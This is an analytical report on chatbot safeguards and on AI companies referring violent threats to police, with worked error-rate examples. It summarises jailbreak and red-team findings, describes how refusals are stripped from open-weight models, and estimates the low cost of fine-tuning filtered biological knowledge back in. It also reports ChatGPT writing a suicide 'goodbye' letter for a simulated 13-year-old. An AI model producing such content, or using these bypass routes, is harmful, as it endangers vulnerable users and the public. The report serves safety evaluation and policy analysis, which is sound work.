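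With OpenAI's full safeguards switched on, even the early version had refused them all, so the classifiers would have protected the public from this fault, at least when users asked directly. But anyone who got past the classifiers would have met little resistance from the model. Testing each layer separately revealed a weakness that a test of the finished product would have missed, in time for OpenAI to fix it before the release.

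### Everyday safeguards

Results for a chatbot's weapons filters are a poor guide to how it treats a teenager who asks about self-harm. Davies (2025), a researcher at the UK AI Security Institute, reported in the talk *State of Jailbreaks* that experts needed about five hours to get help with biological misuse but only ten minutes to get other harmful content.

Recent tests with simulated children suggest that a user may not need any expertise to get past a filter. Newsroom America's *OpenAI's Child Safety Promises Fail in 41% of ChatGPT Responses, Report Finds* (2026) summarises *Safety Not Found*, a November 2026 report by the campaign group Center for Countering Digital Hate (which the article calls the Center for Countering Digital Harm). The group judged 41 per cent of ChatGPT's answers to be harmful. The share rose to 82 per cent when testers used simple ways of getting around refusals.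 ChatGPT wrote a "final goodbye" letter for a simulated 13-year-old and almost never sent the parental alerts that OpenAI had promised for a child in crisis.

These percentages should be treated with some caution because the article does not state how many prompts the group used, how it chose them or what it counted as harmful. Testers looking for dangerous answers naturally ask about dangerous subjects, so the figures do not mean that 41 per cent of what ChatGPT tells children is harmful. The group also campaigns for stricter rules and says its earlier research is helping Oregon's lawsuit against OpenAI.

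That earlier research, published by the Center for Countering Digital Hate as *Fake friend* (2025), is better documented. Researchers created accounts for three invented 13-year-olds, one with mental health problems, one with an eating disorder and one who used drugs. They worked through a set list of prompts in conversations of up to two hours. They then repeated the prompts on a larger scale and judged 638 of 1,200 answers (53 per cent) harmful.

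For *Study says ChatGPT giving teens dangerous advice on drugs, alcohol and suicide*, an Associated Press report carried by PBS, journalists reviewed more than three hours of conversations with ChatGPT. They found that it usually gave a warning before providing detailed, personal plans for drug use, extreme dieting or self-injury. OpenAI replied that it was still working on the problem.

A fall from 53 to 41 per cent would be an improvement if the two tests used the same prompts and standards, but the published summary doesn't show that they did. A second organisation, the Youth AI Safety Institute, reached a similarly harsh verdict. It tried more than 4,000 prompts before and after OpenAI introduced its mode for teenagers in August 2026, and rated ChatGPT an "unacceptable risk" for anyone under 18. Some protections worked, including ChatGPT's refusal to take part in explicit sexual roleplay,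 but others failed, and some got worse in the new mode.

A company that can defend against biological weapons does so badly here partly because these subjects are harder to separate from ordinary life. Millions of people talk to chatbots about food, drugs, sadness and suicide, and a filter that blocked all of it would turn away many who need help. The right answer also depends on the person. Advice on cutting calories may suit an overweight adult but endanger a 13-year-old with an eating disorder, and the company can often only guess the user's age.

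The tests also measure different things. In Anthropic's bounties, hundreds of people searched for a single method that would get the model to answer every question, and the company could claim success even though participants got some harmful answers. The tests with simulated children count individual answers, which is the right measure for self-harm because one answer can be enough to hurt someone.

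A company can therefore truthfully say that its model has very strong safeguards when it means only those against CBRN weapons. A parent who hears that claim could easily assume it covers everything.

### Models that anyone can download

Anyone can download an *open-weight model* and run it without the developer's filters or logs. Users can avoid a separate classifier by not running it. The UK AI Security Institute found that people can cheaply remove a model's trained refusals, and that developers cannot fix weaknesses in copies they no longer control. Davies estimated that open-weight models were about 15 times easier to compromise than closed ones.

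Running a downloaded model lets a user avoid reporting as well as filtering. If someone plans an attack with a model on their own computer, no company has the conversation to review or refer to the police. The people in the known referrals mostly used ordinary accounts, in some cases with their own names and billing addresses, so they don't seem to have been trying to hide. A more careful person has a good reason to switch to a downloaded model, and each news report about a referral makes that reason better known.

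For now, open models are less capable than the best closed ones. The UK AI Security Institute reported in December 2025 that open models were four to eight months behind overall. In a cybersecurity test published in July 2026, it found that two recent open models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, did about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier. The cybersecurity gap had been six to ten months for most of 2025. A joint British and American assessment, also from July 2026, found that Kimi K3, another open model, still trailed the leading US models in cybersecurity.

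These gaps describe average performance on tests, so they do not show when an open model will first be good enough to help with a particular weapon, which is the date that matters most. In biology, an open model could be weaker overall than the best closed models and still contain enough information about one pathogen to be dangerous.

### Removing dangerous training data

Since a user can remove a filter from an open model, some developers try to keep dangerous knowledge out of the model itself by removing certain documents from the *pretraining data*, the huge collection of text from which a model first learns. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) tested this by training several models with 6.9 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that store what a model has learned. It found that filtering out text related to biological threats caused no loss of ability in other subjects.

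They then tried to put the knowledge back through *fine-tuning*, or training a finished model further on new material. The filtered models still resisted after 10,000 training steps on 300 million tokens of text about biological threats, more than ten times the resistance of earlier methods that add safeguards after pretraining.

Resistance to 300 million tokens sounds formidable, but the computing is cheap. A common rule of thumb is that training takes about six arithmetic operations per parameter per token:

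6 × 6.9 billion × 300 million ≈ 1.2 × 10¹⁹ operations

An H100, a chip widely used for AI, could do this training in about nine hours at 40 per cent of its maximum speed. At $3 an hour, that would cost less than $30. An attacker would have more trouble collecting the text, which would fill more than 2,000 ordinary books. They would also need to know how to train a model. A larger model would cost more to train, but the cost would have to be far higher to stop a determined group.

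The filtered models could still reason about the missing information when a user supplied it in the conversation or a search tool found it. Removing data therefore protects best against someone who relies on the model for knowledge that is hard to find elsewhere.

A later study, *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026), found much weaker protection in specialised models that learn from protein sequences instead of ordinary text. Scientists use such models for tasks like predicting how a mutation will affect a protein. The team removed viral proteins from the training data and trained models of up to 3 billion parameters.

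As intended, the filtering made the models worse at predicting the behaviour of viral proteins, especially those of viruses that infect humans, while they remained about as good with other proteins. The effect was stronger in larger models. But fine-tuning on sequences from the excluded virus families restored the lost ability, and the computing cost about $80 even for the largest models.

The two studies are compatible because a protein model needs only sequences, which anyone who has them can use directly for training, while a language model has to recover a wide range of practical knowledge from text that may be incomplete or misleading. The UK AI Security Institute's *Pretraining data filtering in open-weight biological models* (2026) notes that developers have sometimes cited this kind of filtering to justify releasing a model openly. Given the $80 result, that is a poor argument for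 releasing a protein model, at least when the missing sequences are easy to get.

### Is a few months' delay worth having?

If an open model can do today what a guarded model could do six months ago, strong filters mainly delay dangerous uses. The UK AI Security Institute accepts this and argues the delay is still valuable. It calls the period between the discovery of a dangerous ability and its wide availability an "adaptation buffer". During this buffer, people can already use the ability for good purposes, and governments and companies can prepare for its misuse.

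Delaying access to a dangerous ability could reduce the total risk of an attack. Suppose that once anyone can use the ability, the chance of a serious attack is 0.5 per cent a month, and that a defence which removes the danger will take 12 months to build. Without filters, the world is exposed for 12 months, at a total risk of about 6 per cent. If filters on the closed models hold until an open model catches up five months later, the exposure lasts seven months and the risk falls to about 3.5 per cent.

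The filters remove five months of exposure even if nobody builds the defence, but the danger then continues indefinitely, so those five months become a shrinking share of the total. The delay is therefore most valuable when someone uses it to build the defence. This is quite realistic in cybersecurity, where defenders can use the guarded model to find and repair flaws before attackers have an equally good one. Five months is much less useful in biology if the defence is a new vaccine, better ventilation in public buildings or a law on who may buy synthetic DNA.

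The length of the delay also depends on the least protected model that is good enough for the attacker's purpose. In the example, suppose a competitor releases an equally capable closed model after two months, and an attacker can break its safeguards for $300. The delay then lasts two months instead of five, and the risk is about 5 per cent instead of 3.5 per cent. Raising the weakest company's safeguards to the level of the best would restore the five-month delay without any change to open models.

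## Whether reviewers can tell a real threat from talk

Whether a company should report more threats or fewer depends partly on how well its software and staff can identify users who mean what they write. Because so few chatbot users are planning an attack, even a very accurate system will flag mostly harmless people.

### A worked example

The *base rate* is the proportion of all users who pose a real threat. As an invented example, suppose that ten of a service's million users are planning violence. Software flags nine of them, but it also flags one in every thousand of the other users, or about 1,000 people. Because the base rate is so low, fewer than 1 per cent of the flagged users are planning violence.

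Staff then read the flagged conversations. Suppose they clear 98 per cent of the harmless people and flag 80 per cent of the planners for reporting. The company then reports about 20 harmless people and seven planners, so roughly a quarter of the people it reports are a real threat. The software missed one planner, and the reviewers wrongly cleared two.

The same result comes from multiplying odds:

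Odds = (10 / 999,990) × (0.9 / 0.001) × (0.8 / 0.02) ≈ 0.00001 × 900 × 40 = 0.36

The first term is the base rate. A flag multiplies the odds that a user is a planner by 900 (the second term), and a reviewer's decision to keep the case multiplies them by another 40 (the third). Odds of 0.36 to 1 are a probability of 0.36 / 1.36, or about 26 per cent.

The table changes one assumption at a time.

| Assumption changed | Planners reported | Harmless people reported | Planners as a share of reports |
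|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.2 | 20 | 26% |
| Software flags 1% of harmless users, not 0.1% | 7.2 | 200 | 3.5% |
| One user in a million is a planner, not ten | 0.7 | 20 | 3.5% |
| Reviewers clear 90% of harmless people, not 98% | 7.2 | 100 | 7% |
| Software catches five planners, not nine | 4 | 20 | 17% |
| Reviewers keep every planner | 9 | 20 | 31% |

The share of reports that are right depends mostly on the base rate and the software's false positive rate. Catching more planners barely changes that share, because the software already catches 90 per cent of them and cannot go above 100. The false positive rate can easily be ten times higher or lower. A company cannot control the base rate, and nobody knows what it is.

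Reviewers may clear fewer than 98 per cent of the harmless people, because the software flags the harmless conversations that look most like threats. Reviewers also see about 112 flagged people for every planner. A reviewer who handles 20 cases a day would see a real planner about once every six working days, and could easily get into the habit of dismissing cases.

### What threat assessors look for

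Behavioural threat assessment professionals look at what a person does and communicates, not at whether they fit a profile. *Mass Attacks in Public Spaces* (2023), a U.S. Secret Service study of attacks between 2016 and 2020, found that attackers showed a range of worrying behaviour in different parts of their lives as they moved towards violence. According to Courthouse News, the study covered 200 attackers in 173 attacks, and most of the attackers had caused relatives, friends, classmates, colleagues or others to worry beforehand.

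This is good evidence that warning signs exist, but it comes from looking back at people who did attack, so it doesn't show how many people with the same signs never hurt anyone. Suppose ten people in a million are planning an attack, and 90 per cent of planners and 1 per cent of everyone else have worried a colleague or relative. Nine planners would have caused worry, and so would about 10,000 other people.

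*Leakage*, which means telling a third party about an intention to do harm, is a warning sign that matters especially for chatbots. *Leaking in Intimate Partner Homicide*, a review of research on people who kill their partners, lists it as one of eight potential warning signs, along with direct threats to the victim and identification with earlier attackers. Researchers also use a broader term, *leaking*, which includes fantasies about an offence and a preoccupation with similar ones. A company that reacts to the broader sign will find more attackers, but also many people who only have a morbid interest in crime.

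Peterson, Erickson and colleagues (2021), in *Communication of Intent to Do Harm Preceding Mass Public Shootings*, studied 170 people who carried out mass public shootings in the United States between 1966 and 2019. Of these, 79 (46.5 per cent) had told someone they intended to do harm. Earlier studies they cite put the share between 58 and 87 per cent. The highest figure comes from a study of the 15 deadliest shootings over two decades, which journalists and investigators had probably examined most closely. The true share among the 170 may therefore be higher than 46.5 per cent, since some attackers will have told people who never came forward.

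Young attackers were much more likely to tell someone. Of the 21 aged 20 or under, 18 did, as did 12 of the 13 who attacked primary or secondary schools. If attackers confide in chatbots as they do in people, monitoring is most likely to work for school shootings, though 13 attackers is a very small sample.

Most of these warnings would have been hard for a company to use. Only 35 of the 79 people threatened a shooting, while the other 44 spoke of violence in general. Of the 79, 52 gave their warning in person and ten gave it online. A system that could read everything these 170 people had posted online would have found a warning from about 6 per cent of them.

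That figure is a poor forecast for chatbots, because the data end in 2019 and many of the shootings happened before most people had internet access. People may also tell a chatbot things they would never tell a colleague. The attacker in Tumbler Ridge described gun violence to ChatGPT over several days. The software in the example cannot catch planners who never mention their plans, and no comparable study has measured how many attackers confide in a chatbot first, so nobody knows whether it could catch nine out of ten.

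A warning can also come too late. *The Tree of Life Synagogue Attack* examines the 2018 attack in Pittsburgh using TRAP-18, a structured list of 18 warning signs for terrorist violence. The attacker posted often on Gab, a social network, but the only post that clearly announced an attack appeared about a minute before it began. He had posted less during the preceding week and nothing the day before. Software that looks for alarming messages would have had fewer posts to check as the attack approached.

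Peterson and colleagues also found a strong link between leakage and suicidal feelings. Of the 53 attackers who had been suicidal before the shooting, 35 had told someone that they intended to do harm. Someone who writes mostly about wanting to die may therefore also be a danger to other people. This makes it harder for reviewers to sort conversations into self-harm and threats to others, which OpenAI has treated very differently.

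### Does structured judgement work?

Lists such as TRAP-18 support *structured professional judgement*, in which an assessor considers a fixed set of signs and then reaches an overall view. It is very hard to test how well this method predicts mass attacks. If one in 1,000 assessed people would go on to attack, researchers would have to follow 10,000 people to observe about ten attacks. No responsible assessor would agree to leave the most worrying people alone, but the test would require this because a successful intervention makes a correct prediction look wrong.

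Researchers therefore often apply such lists to past attacks, as the Tree of Life study does. This can show that signs were present, but the researchers already know how the case ended, and a list that fits every past attacker could also fit thousands of harmless people.

A company's reviewers also have less information than a professional assessor, who can return a month later to see what has changed. A chat log won't show that the user has given away their belongings or stopped going to work unless the user mentions it.

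### What language models can detect

Few researchers have tested whether software can recognise an intention to hurt people. *Large Language Models for Detection of Life-Threatening Texts* (2025) tested open models on texts about self-harm or harm to others, and found only a few earlier studies, several of them about threats in Urdu. Human judgement is also an unreliable standard for comparison. *Uncovering Hidden Violent Tendencies in LLMs* (2025) notes that people often disagree about what counts as violent content, and that language models struggle with offline context, such as a feud that makes an innocent phrase threatening.

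The closest recent test, *AICompanionBench* (2026), had 20 language models sort conversations with AI companions (chatbots that play a friend or partner) into types of harm or label them harmless. The false positive rate ranged from 3 per cent for Qwen3-4B-thinking, a small open model, to 90 per cent for Mistral-medium-3, which labelled 417 of 465 harmless conversations as harmful. Manipulation and physical or verbal aggression, where the intention is often implicit, were among the hardest categories.

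Even the lowest of these false positive rates, 3 per cent, is 30 times the 0.1 per cent in the worked example. At that rate, the software would flag about 30,000 harmless people, reviewers would report 600 of them, and only about 1 per cent of the people reported would be planners. The comparison is harsh, because companion chats contain a lot of dramatic role-play and the test covered many kinds of harm. Most ordinary traffic is easier to clear, and a company can choose a higher cut-off. Still, the result shows that 0.1 per cent is hard to achieve for this kind of judgement.

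A model that raises too many alarms can also miss real harm. In the same test, 16 of the 20 models had a precision below 80 per cent on the harmless label. Precision normally means the share of conversations given a label that were labelled correctly, so more than a fifth of the conversations each of these models labelled harmless were harmful.

Two detectors can have the same accuracy score even if one raises so many false alarms that it is useless. *OrgForge-IT* (2026) used invented company records to test how well models find employees who threaten their own company's security. DeepSeek v3.2 and Llama 3.3 70B both scored 0.80 on a common measure of accuracy, but DeepSeek had a false positive rate of 2.1 per cent and escalated three people, while Llama had a rate of 81.3 per cent and escalated 41. The study concerns workplace records, not violent messages, but the same could happen with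 any rare threat. A company that advertised only its detector's accuracy would omit the most important figure, the false positive rate.

A mental health study shows one way to estimate how many cases software misses. *Beyond Simulations* (2026) audited 20,000 real conversations with a mental health chatbot for signs of suicide risk or self-harm. Clinicians read a random sample of 600 without knowing what the software had decided. If such a sample contains no missed cases, the *rule of three* puts an upper limit on the true rate, with 95 per cent confidence. The limit is the rate *p* at which 600 conversations would contain no missed case only 5 per cent of the time:

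(1 − p)⁶⁰⁰ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3 / 600 = 0.5 per cent

A random sample of 600 users is too small to show how often a company's software misses people planning violence. If ten users in a million are planners, the sample would contain an average of 0.006 planners, so the company would almost certainly find none even if the software missed every planner. To show that the software misses fewer than one planner per million users, the company would have to check about three million users and find no missed planners. It would learn more from rechecking the users who scored just below the cut-off and the cases its reviewers dismissed, where missed planners are most likely to be.

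### OpenAI's count of referrals

OpenAI's figure of more than 200 referrals between July and September 2026 is the only company-wide count available. Rijo reports that OpenAI says these referrals "are making a positive difference in disrupting violent plots" and links to two news stories as evidence. One is about the Brazilian farmer, who has denied guilt through his lawyer. The other is about a cyberstalking case in South Palm Beach, Florida, and cyberstalking need not involve a plot to attack anyone. Even if both referrals prevented serious harm, they are about 1 per cent of the total, and OpenAI chose them.

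OpenAI's quarterly count of referrals is low for such a large service. Cheon, Joo and colleagues (2026), in *When Is Disclosing Private Conversations with AI to the State Justified?*, cite an estimate that around a tenth of the world's adults, more than 500 million people, had adopted ChatGPT by July 2025. At the rate in the worked example, 500 million users would produce about 13,500 referrals, nearly 70 times OpenAI's quarterly figure. The comparison is rough because the example doesn't specify a period. The count could be low because real planners are much rarer than ten in a million, because they seldom tell ChatGPT their plans, or because OpenAI refers only the clearest cases.

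The number of users OpenAI referred would be far more informative alongside three missing numbers: how many users the software flagged, how many of those the reviewers cleared, and how many of the cleared users were planning violence. Suppose the software flagged 2,000 users, and the reviewers cleared 1,800 and referred the other 200. If one in 1,000 of the cleared users was planning violence, the reviewers missed about two. If the software flagged two million users instead and the reviewers still referred 200, the same error rate would mean they missed about 2,000, ten times the number they referred.

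The third missing number is how often the police found a real danger. If they found a danger in 150 of 200 cases, OpenAI's threshold might be too high, since many slightly weaker cases would probably be real too. If they found a danger in only five of the 200, most of the people referred would have faced police attention needlessly. Police results also need careful interpretation, since finding no weapon does not prove a threat was empty, and officers may arrest someone for words alone, as happened in Florida.

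OpenAI's first Community Safety Report could supply some of these numbers. It is due in early 2027 and will cover July to December 2026, and OpenAI plans to update it every six months. According to Rijo, OpenAI has promised to explain how it trains its systems to detect, investigate and respond to violence and similar problems. The report should also include anonymised examples, changes to policies and safeguards, and "relevant data".

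OpenAI has promised to share "meaningful findings" but has not specified which data it will publish, so it can decide what is meaningful. It has not committed to publishing referrals by country, the number of accounts it bans or the number of chats it ends automatically. Readers would learn little about how good OpenAI's reviewers are from a report that gave many well-chosen examples but no count of flagged or cleared users.

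### Comparing thresholds by their errors

Outsiders cannot calculate error rates from the published thresholds. Cheon and colleagues examined 27 public documents from six US companies and found that none specified which facts lead to a referral or required the target to be identifiable. Only OpenAI stated that people make the decision, and only OpenAI limited referrals to imminent risks to life or physical safety. That limit holds only if OpenAI's safety notice takes priority over its privacy policy, which allows the company to share data with governments to protect rights and property.

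Google and xAI describe only broad purposes for disclosure, such as protecting safety, rights or property. Meta and Microsoft mention emergencies but also allow disclosure in other situations. Wording this broad could cover almost any alarming conversation, so a company's error rate depends on rules that users cannot see.

Cheon and colleagues propose a narrow rule that companies should normally report to law enforcement only imminent threats against an identifiable person, place or group. They recognise that this would miss someone who is clearly preparing an attack but hasn't named a date or victim. They therefore allow an exception if the conversation shows concrete preparations, such as getting a weapon or scouting a location, and a human reviewer has confirmed that the user intends to attack and could realistically do so.

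Without an exception, a narrow rule could miss most attackers. In Peterson and colleagues' data, only 35 of 170 attackers had specifically threatened a shooting, and even those threats may not have named a place or time. The exception would catch some of the attackers the rule missed, but not those who talk about violence only in general terms.

OpenAI's more flexible threshold should catch more attackers than the narrow rule, but also more harmless people. Cheon and colleagues warn that such flexibility can lead companies to report people for what they might do instead of what their conversations show they are planning. A duty to report on reasonable suspicion, with no test of imminence, would go further.

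The worked example can show how the errors might change. Suppose three rules produce these invented results among the same million users, ten of whom are planners:

| Rule | Planners reported | Planners missed | Harmless people reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specific, imminent threat to an identifiable target | 2 | 8 | 1 |
| Imminent and credible risk, judged from context | 7 | 3 | 20 |
| Reasonable suspicion, however distant the attack | 8 | 2 | 300 |

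Moving from the first rule to the second adds reports on five planners and 19 harmless people, so about one in five of the extra reports is correct. Moving from the second to the third adds reports on one planner and 280 harmless people.

The third rule can still look acceptable on average, because 8 of its 308 reports, about 1 in 39, concern planners. Under the earlier assumptions about the harm of attacks and police visits, reporting is worthwhile if more than about 1 in 200 of the people reported would attack. Only 1 in 281 of the extra reports concerns a planner, so they fall short of that even if every planner would attack. A company or legislature that looked only at the average would lower the reporting threshold too far.

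The third rule could be the best one if it found two more planners, instead of one, along with the 280 harmless people. The extra reports would then be worthwhile under the same assumptions. The choice can therefore depend on one or two people in a million, a difference far too small to measure with the figures companies publish now.

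## Whether reporting prevents harm, and what it costs

A report to the police prevents harm only if officers stop something that would otherwise have happened. Prevention is hard to prove because a prevented attack and an empty threat look much the same afterwards. The public evidence on AI companies' referrals consists of a few news stories. Research on therapists, child abuse reports and government surveillance is more systematic, but it is not about chatbots.

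### Three cases

One of the two successes OpenAI cites is the Florida cyberstalking case. A 25-year-old financial analyst kept calling and texting his former girlfriend from temporary phone numbers after she left him in March 2026 and tried to block him. According to a Chinese account of the case, 爱范儿's *第一个被AI报警抓进去的人* (2026), he also told ChatGPT that he would wait for her outside her gym with flowers, then shoot her and himself if she refused to take him back. He told ChatGPT that she did not know about these threats.

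OpenAI reported him to the FBI, which passed the chats to the local sheriff's office about six days before his arrest on 29 May. A detective compared the chats with the man's texts to the woman and judged the threat credible. The man pleaded guilty to three charges, including stalking. AppSo's *第一个被AI 报警抓进去的人* (2026) reports that the judge gave him eight years' probation, banned him from contacting her or having guns, and ordered him to complete a psychological programme.

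The referral very probably protected the woman from further harassment, but it is less clear that it prevented a murder. The man told ChatGPT he had bought a rifle, a pistol and a shotgun, but his lawyer later said he owned no guns, according to *챗GPT에 살해 계획 털어놓은 美 남성 오픈AI 신고로 체포* (박, 2026). He also wrote that he would kill her by the end of the month. Asia Business Daily's *US Man Who Told ChatGPT "I'll Kill My Ex-Girlfriend" Arrested* dates the conversation to March, which would mean his deadline passed two months before the arrest. He may still have been dangerous, since he was still pursuing her and could have bought a gun later.

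OECD's *ChatGPT Detects and Reports Murder Plan, Leading to Arrest in Florida* (2026), an entry in an AI incident database, concludes that reporting the plan "plausibly prevented harm". This is fair, but the entry is an AI-generated summary of the news and adds no evidence.

OpenAI's other example is the Brazilian farmer. BBC News Mundo's *Peligrosa consulta hecha a Chatgpt provocó que la Policía lo detuviera* (2026) reports that he exchanged messages with ChatGPT for almost two months and allegedly planned to kill his son before 20 June. Police arrested him on 19 June, three days after Brazil's Ministry of Justice alerted them. They found four bottles of unidentified substances and a rope tied in a noose. The officer in charge said the search confirmed everything the platform had told them.

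That claim goes further than the evidence. Police thought the noose might point to suicide, and in September they were still waiting for tests on the seized items. They were also checking whether the farmer had contacted a hitman, as he had told ChatGPT. Confirmation from a hitman would be much better evidence than anything found in the house. A court released the farmer in August because the investigation had taken too long, and prosecutors had not charged him by mid-September.

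In a third case, reported by Particle News, an elite French police unit arrested a 37-year-old man in Strasbourg on 3 April 2026 after he asked ChatGPT how to get a gun to kill an intelligence agent. The FBI had alerted France, presumably after a report from OpenAI. Police found no weapon, and prosecutors dropped the case because he had only asked an AI questions. He had a history of psychiatric problems and was hospitalized involuntarily after leaving custody.

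It is possible that no one was about to die in any of the three cases. The Florida case comes closest to showing that reporting prevented harm, because the man was already acting against his target outside the chat. There is no evidence of such action in the Strasbourg case. OpenAI made more than 200 referrals in a single quarter, so these three cases are weak evidence about the typical referral.

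### What police can do before a crime

Merely planning a murder is often not a crime. Brazilian law normally requires the person to have started carrying it out, and US law on attempted crimes generally requires a substantial step towards the act. Even a detailed plan in a chat log may therefore not support a charge for the murder being planned.

Police can look for another offence. In Florida, the analyst's calls and texts to his former girlfriend were enough for a stalking charge, whatever he meant by his messages to ChatGPT. The referral was still useful, because police learned from it about a plan the victim did not know about and so could not have reported.

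Courts can also restrict someone without convicting them. The Brazilian farmer has to wear an electronic monitor and stay away from his son and the boy's mother. In Florida and about twenty other US states, a judge can temporarily take away a person's guns on evidence that they are dangerous. These measures make an attack harder even if the police never find out whether the person intended one, but they restrict people who may have done nothing except write to a chatbot.

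Officers without grounds to do more can visit, ask questions and leave. A visit may frighten someone out of a plan or alert their family, but the effect would have to last. The Tumbler Ridge attack came about eight months after OpenAI's ban, so a single conversation with an officer in June 2025 might have made no difference by February. Preventing an attack that far off usually requires someone to keep in touch with the person.

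Police can also overreact. The Western Journal's *Florida Boy, 13, Arrested from School After Police Say He Asked ChatGPT* describes a September 2025 case in which a school's monitoring software, not OpenAI, alerted a deputy on campus that someone had asked ChatGPT how to kill a friend in class. The deputy arrested a 13-year-old, who said he was "just trolling". A careful reviewer might have suggested calling his parents instead.

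### Homicide after duty-to-warn laws

The closest thing to a natural experiment on reporting comes from US state laws for therapists. After the *Tarasoff* judgment, states adopted different rules at different times, and only some required therapists to act on a patient's threat. If mandatory reporting saves lives, homicide should fall in the states that require it, relative to the others.

Edwards (2014), in *Doing Their Duty*, found instead that mandatory laws raised a state's homicide rate by 0.4 a year per 100,000 people, or 5 per cent. These figures imply a starting rate of about 8. In a state with ten million people, the increase would mean about 40 more homicides each year.

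He used a *fixed-effects model*, which in simplified form looks like this:

ln(hₛₜ) = aₛ + bₜ + β × Dₛₜ + other factors

Here hₛₜ is the homicide rate in state *s* and year *t*. The term aₛ covers lasting differences between states, such as Louisiana always having more homicides than Vermont, and bₜ covers nationwide changes in a given year. Dₛₜ is 1 if the state has a mandatory law that year and 0 otherwise, so β measures the effect of the law. Suppose that homicide falls from 8 to 7 per 100,000 in states that change nothing, and from 8 to 7.4 in a state that adopts a mandatory law. The estimated effect of the law would be an increase of about 0.4 per 100,000, even though the rate fell in both cases.

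Edwards's explanation is that some patients know their therapist may report them, so they avoid treatment that would have prevented violence. In the abstract of his 2010 draft, reproduced in the blog post *Tarasoff Duty to Warn Increases Homicide Rate by 9%, after Enactment* (2010), he adds that therapists have an incentive to avoid the most dangerous patients.

The result held up in Edwards's own checks, but its size is open to doubt for good reasons. States did not adopt these laws at random. A state might pass one after a notorious killing or while violence was already rising, and part of that rise would then appear in the model as an effect of the law. Homicide rates also varied widely in the 1980s and 1990s, as the crack cocaine trade grew and shrank at different times in different places. State and year terms can't fully adjust for a change that affects some states earlier than others.

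The estimate also seems large for the proposed cause. If people who would otherwise have been in therapy committed 10 per cent of homicides, the laws would have had to increase that group's killings by 50 per cent to raise the total by 5 per cent. If the group committed only 5 per cent of homicides, its killings would have had to double. The blog post's heading gives an increase of 9 per cent for the 2010 draft, nearly twice the published figure, which suggests that the estimate is sensitive to how the analysis is done.

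A weaker, more defensible reading is that the study found no sign that mandatory warnings reduced homicide and some evidence that they increased it. That is a reason to doubt *Tarasoff* as a model for AI companies.

Part of the mechanism might also apply to ChatGPT. A user who fears the police may stop confiding in it, and a company that fears a lawsuit may ban alarming users early, after which it can no longer see what they write. But the benefit of confiding in ChatGPT is much less certain than the benefit of treatment by a trained therapist, and some users might even talk to a person instead. Edwards's result also concerns mandatory laws, so it is stronger evidence against a legal duty to report than against OpenAI's present policy, though users may fear a police visit just as much under either.

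### What too many reports do to investigators

When companies have to report and face penalties only for reporting too little, they can send police more reports than they can handle, as the CyberTipline shows. For a 2024 study, *The Strengths and Weaknesses of the Online Child Safety Ecosystem*, Grossman, Pfefferkorn and colleagues at Stanford University interviewed 66 people, including police officers and staff at technology companies and the clearing house. Officers said they could not investigate every report and had no good way to decide which to open first. Two reports could look almost identical even though only one would lead to a child who was being abused at that moment.

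In many reports, companies left out details that would have helped to identify the user or judge the urgency, or did not indicate that an image was a widely shared meme. If a company did not state that an employee had viewed a file, investigators might need a warrant to open it. The study is based on interviews, so it can explain what slows the system down but cannot measure how many children the police reached too late.

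Violent threats could cause the same problem at a much smaller scale, since each one may need a visit. In the invented example from the previous section, a rule based on imminent and credible risk produced 27 reports, seven of them about people planning violence. A rule based on reasonable suspicion produced 308 reports, eight of them about planners. Suppose the police have time to investigate only 27. Under the first rule, they reach all seven planners. Under the second, if they cannot tell the reports apart and pick 27 at random, the expected number of planners they reach is

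27 × 8 / 308 ≈ 0.7

Under a looser rule, the reports would then include one more planner, but police would find about six fewer. Police would not actually choose reports at random, but they can set priorities only if the reports contain enough detail.

OpenAI's reports to the police on violence are not always complete. In the farmer's case, it left out ChatGPT's replies and did not explain why to the BBC, whose report is carried in InternetUA's *Бразильця заарештували після того, як він розповів ChatGPT, що хоче вбити сина* (2026). The criminal lawyer Maíra Fernandes says there that investigators need the entire conversation, because the replies could show whether ChatGPT steered him. Leaving out the replies does little to protect the user's privacy once the police have his own messages.

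OpenAI's threat reports are not yet numerous enough to overwhelm police. The company made two hundred referrals in three months, spread over several countries, and the Brazilian police officer said the farmer's case was only the third of its kind in the country. A legal duty to report threats, with fines for missing them, could quickly increase the number of reports.

### Do people stop confiding?

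The best-known evidence that surveillance changes what people look up comes from Wikipedia. In *Chilling Effects* (2016), the legal scholar Jonathon Penney compared monthly visits to 48 articles on terrorism-related subjects, such as al-Qaeda and car bombs, before and after Edward Snowden revealed the extent of US government surveillance in June 2013. Traffic dropped by roughly 20 per cent, and the longer-term trend changed from growth to decline.

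Almost all of those readers were surely harmless, and the timing fits a reaction to Snowden's disclosures, so this looks like law-abiding people avoiding lawful information. But the data can't rule out other causes, since interest in terrorism also rises and falls with the news. Penney could see only total page views, and nobody asked the missing readers why they had stayed away.

The effect on chatbot users could be larger, because people tell a chatbot far more than they reveal by opening an encyclopedia page, and they usually do so from an account that identifies them. It could also be smaller, because Snowden's disclosures dominated the news for months, while many people who use ChatGPT have probably never heard of its referral policy. The Florida woman reportedly wrote to Claude as if to a diary more than a year after OpenAI's policy had caused an outcry.

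AppSo argues that fear of monitoring may lead users to censor themselves and may hide the people who need help, but it gives no data. The case for a chilling effect on chatbot users is mostly an analogy, because no published experiment seems to have compared what users disclose when told that the company may report them with what other users disclose when told nothing.

It is still possible to work out how strong the effect would have to be. Suppose 100 people who are planning violence confide in a chatbot, and it persuades 10 per cent of them to give up or get help. Without any reporting, that prevents 10 attacks. Now suppose the company reports 70 of them and police visits stop one in five, or 14. The chatbot persuades a tenth of the remaining 86, so the total is about 22.6. If a share *f* of the planners stay silent because they fear a report, and nobody else helps them, reporting prevents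 more attacks than silence as long as

22.6 × (1 − f) > 10, so f < 0.56

The policy would do more harm than good only if more than half the planners stopped confiding. If police visits stop only one planner in 20, the total falls to about 13.2 and that threshold falls to about 24 per cent. Reporting can therefore withstand much more self-censorship when the police are effective.

These invented numbers leave out the harmless users, who probably suffer most of the harm from reporting. For each person planning violence, there may be thousands who are suicidal, ashamed or frightened by their own thoughts. If even a few of them stop asking for help, the damage could outweigh the benefit of preventing several attacks, and a count of referrals would not show it.

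### Between silence and the police

*No duty to warn in California* (2014) explains that since 2013 California law has clearly imposed on therapists only a duty to protect, not a duty to warn. A therapist who thinks a warning would make the patient more dangerous can take other steps, and is liable only if those steps were negligent.

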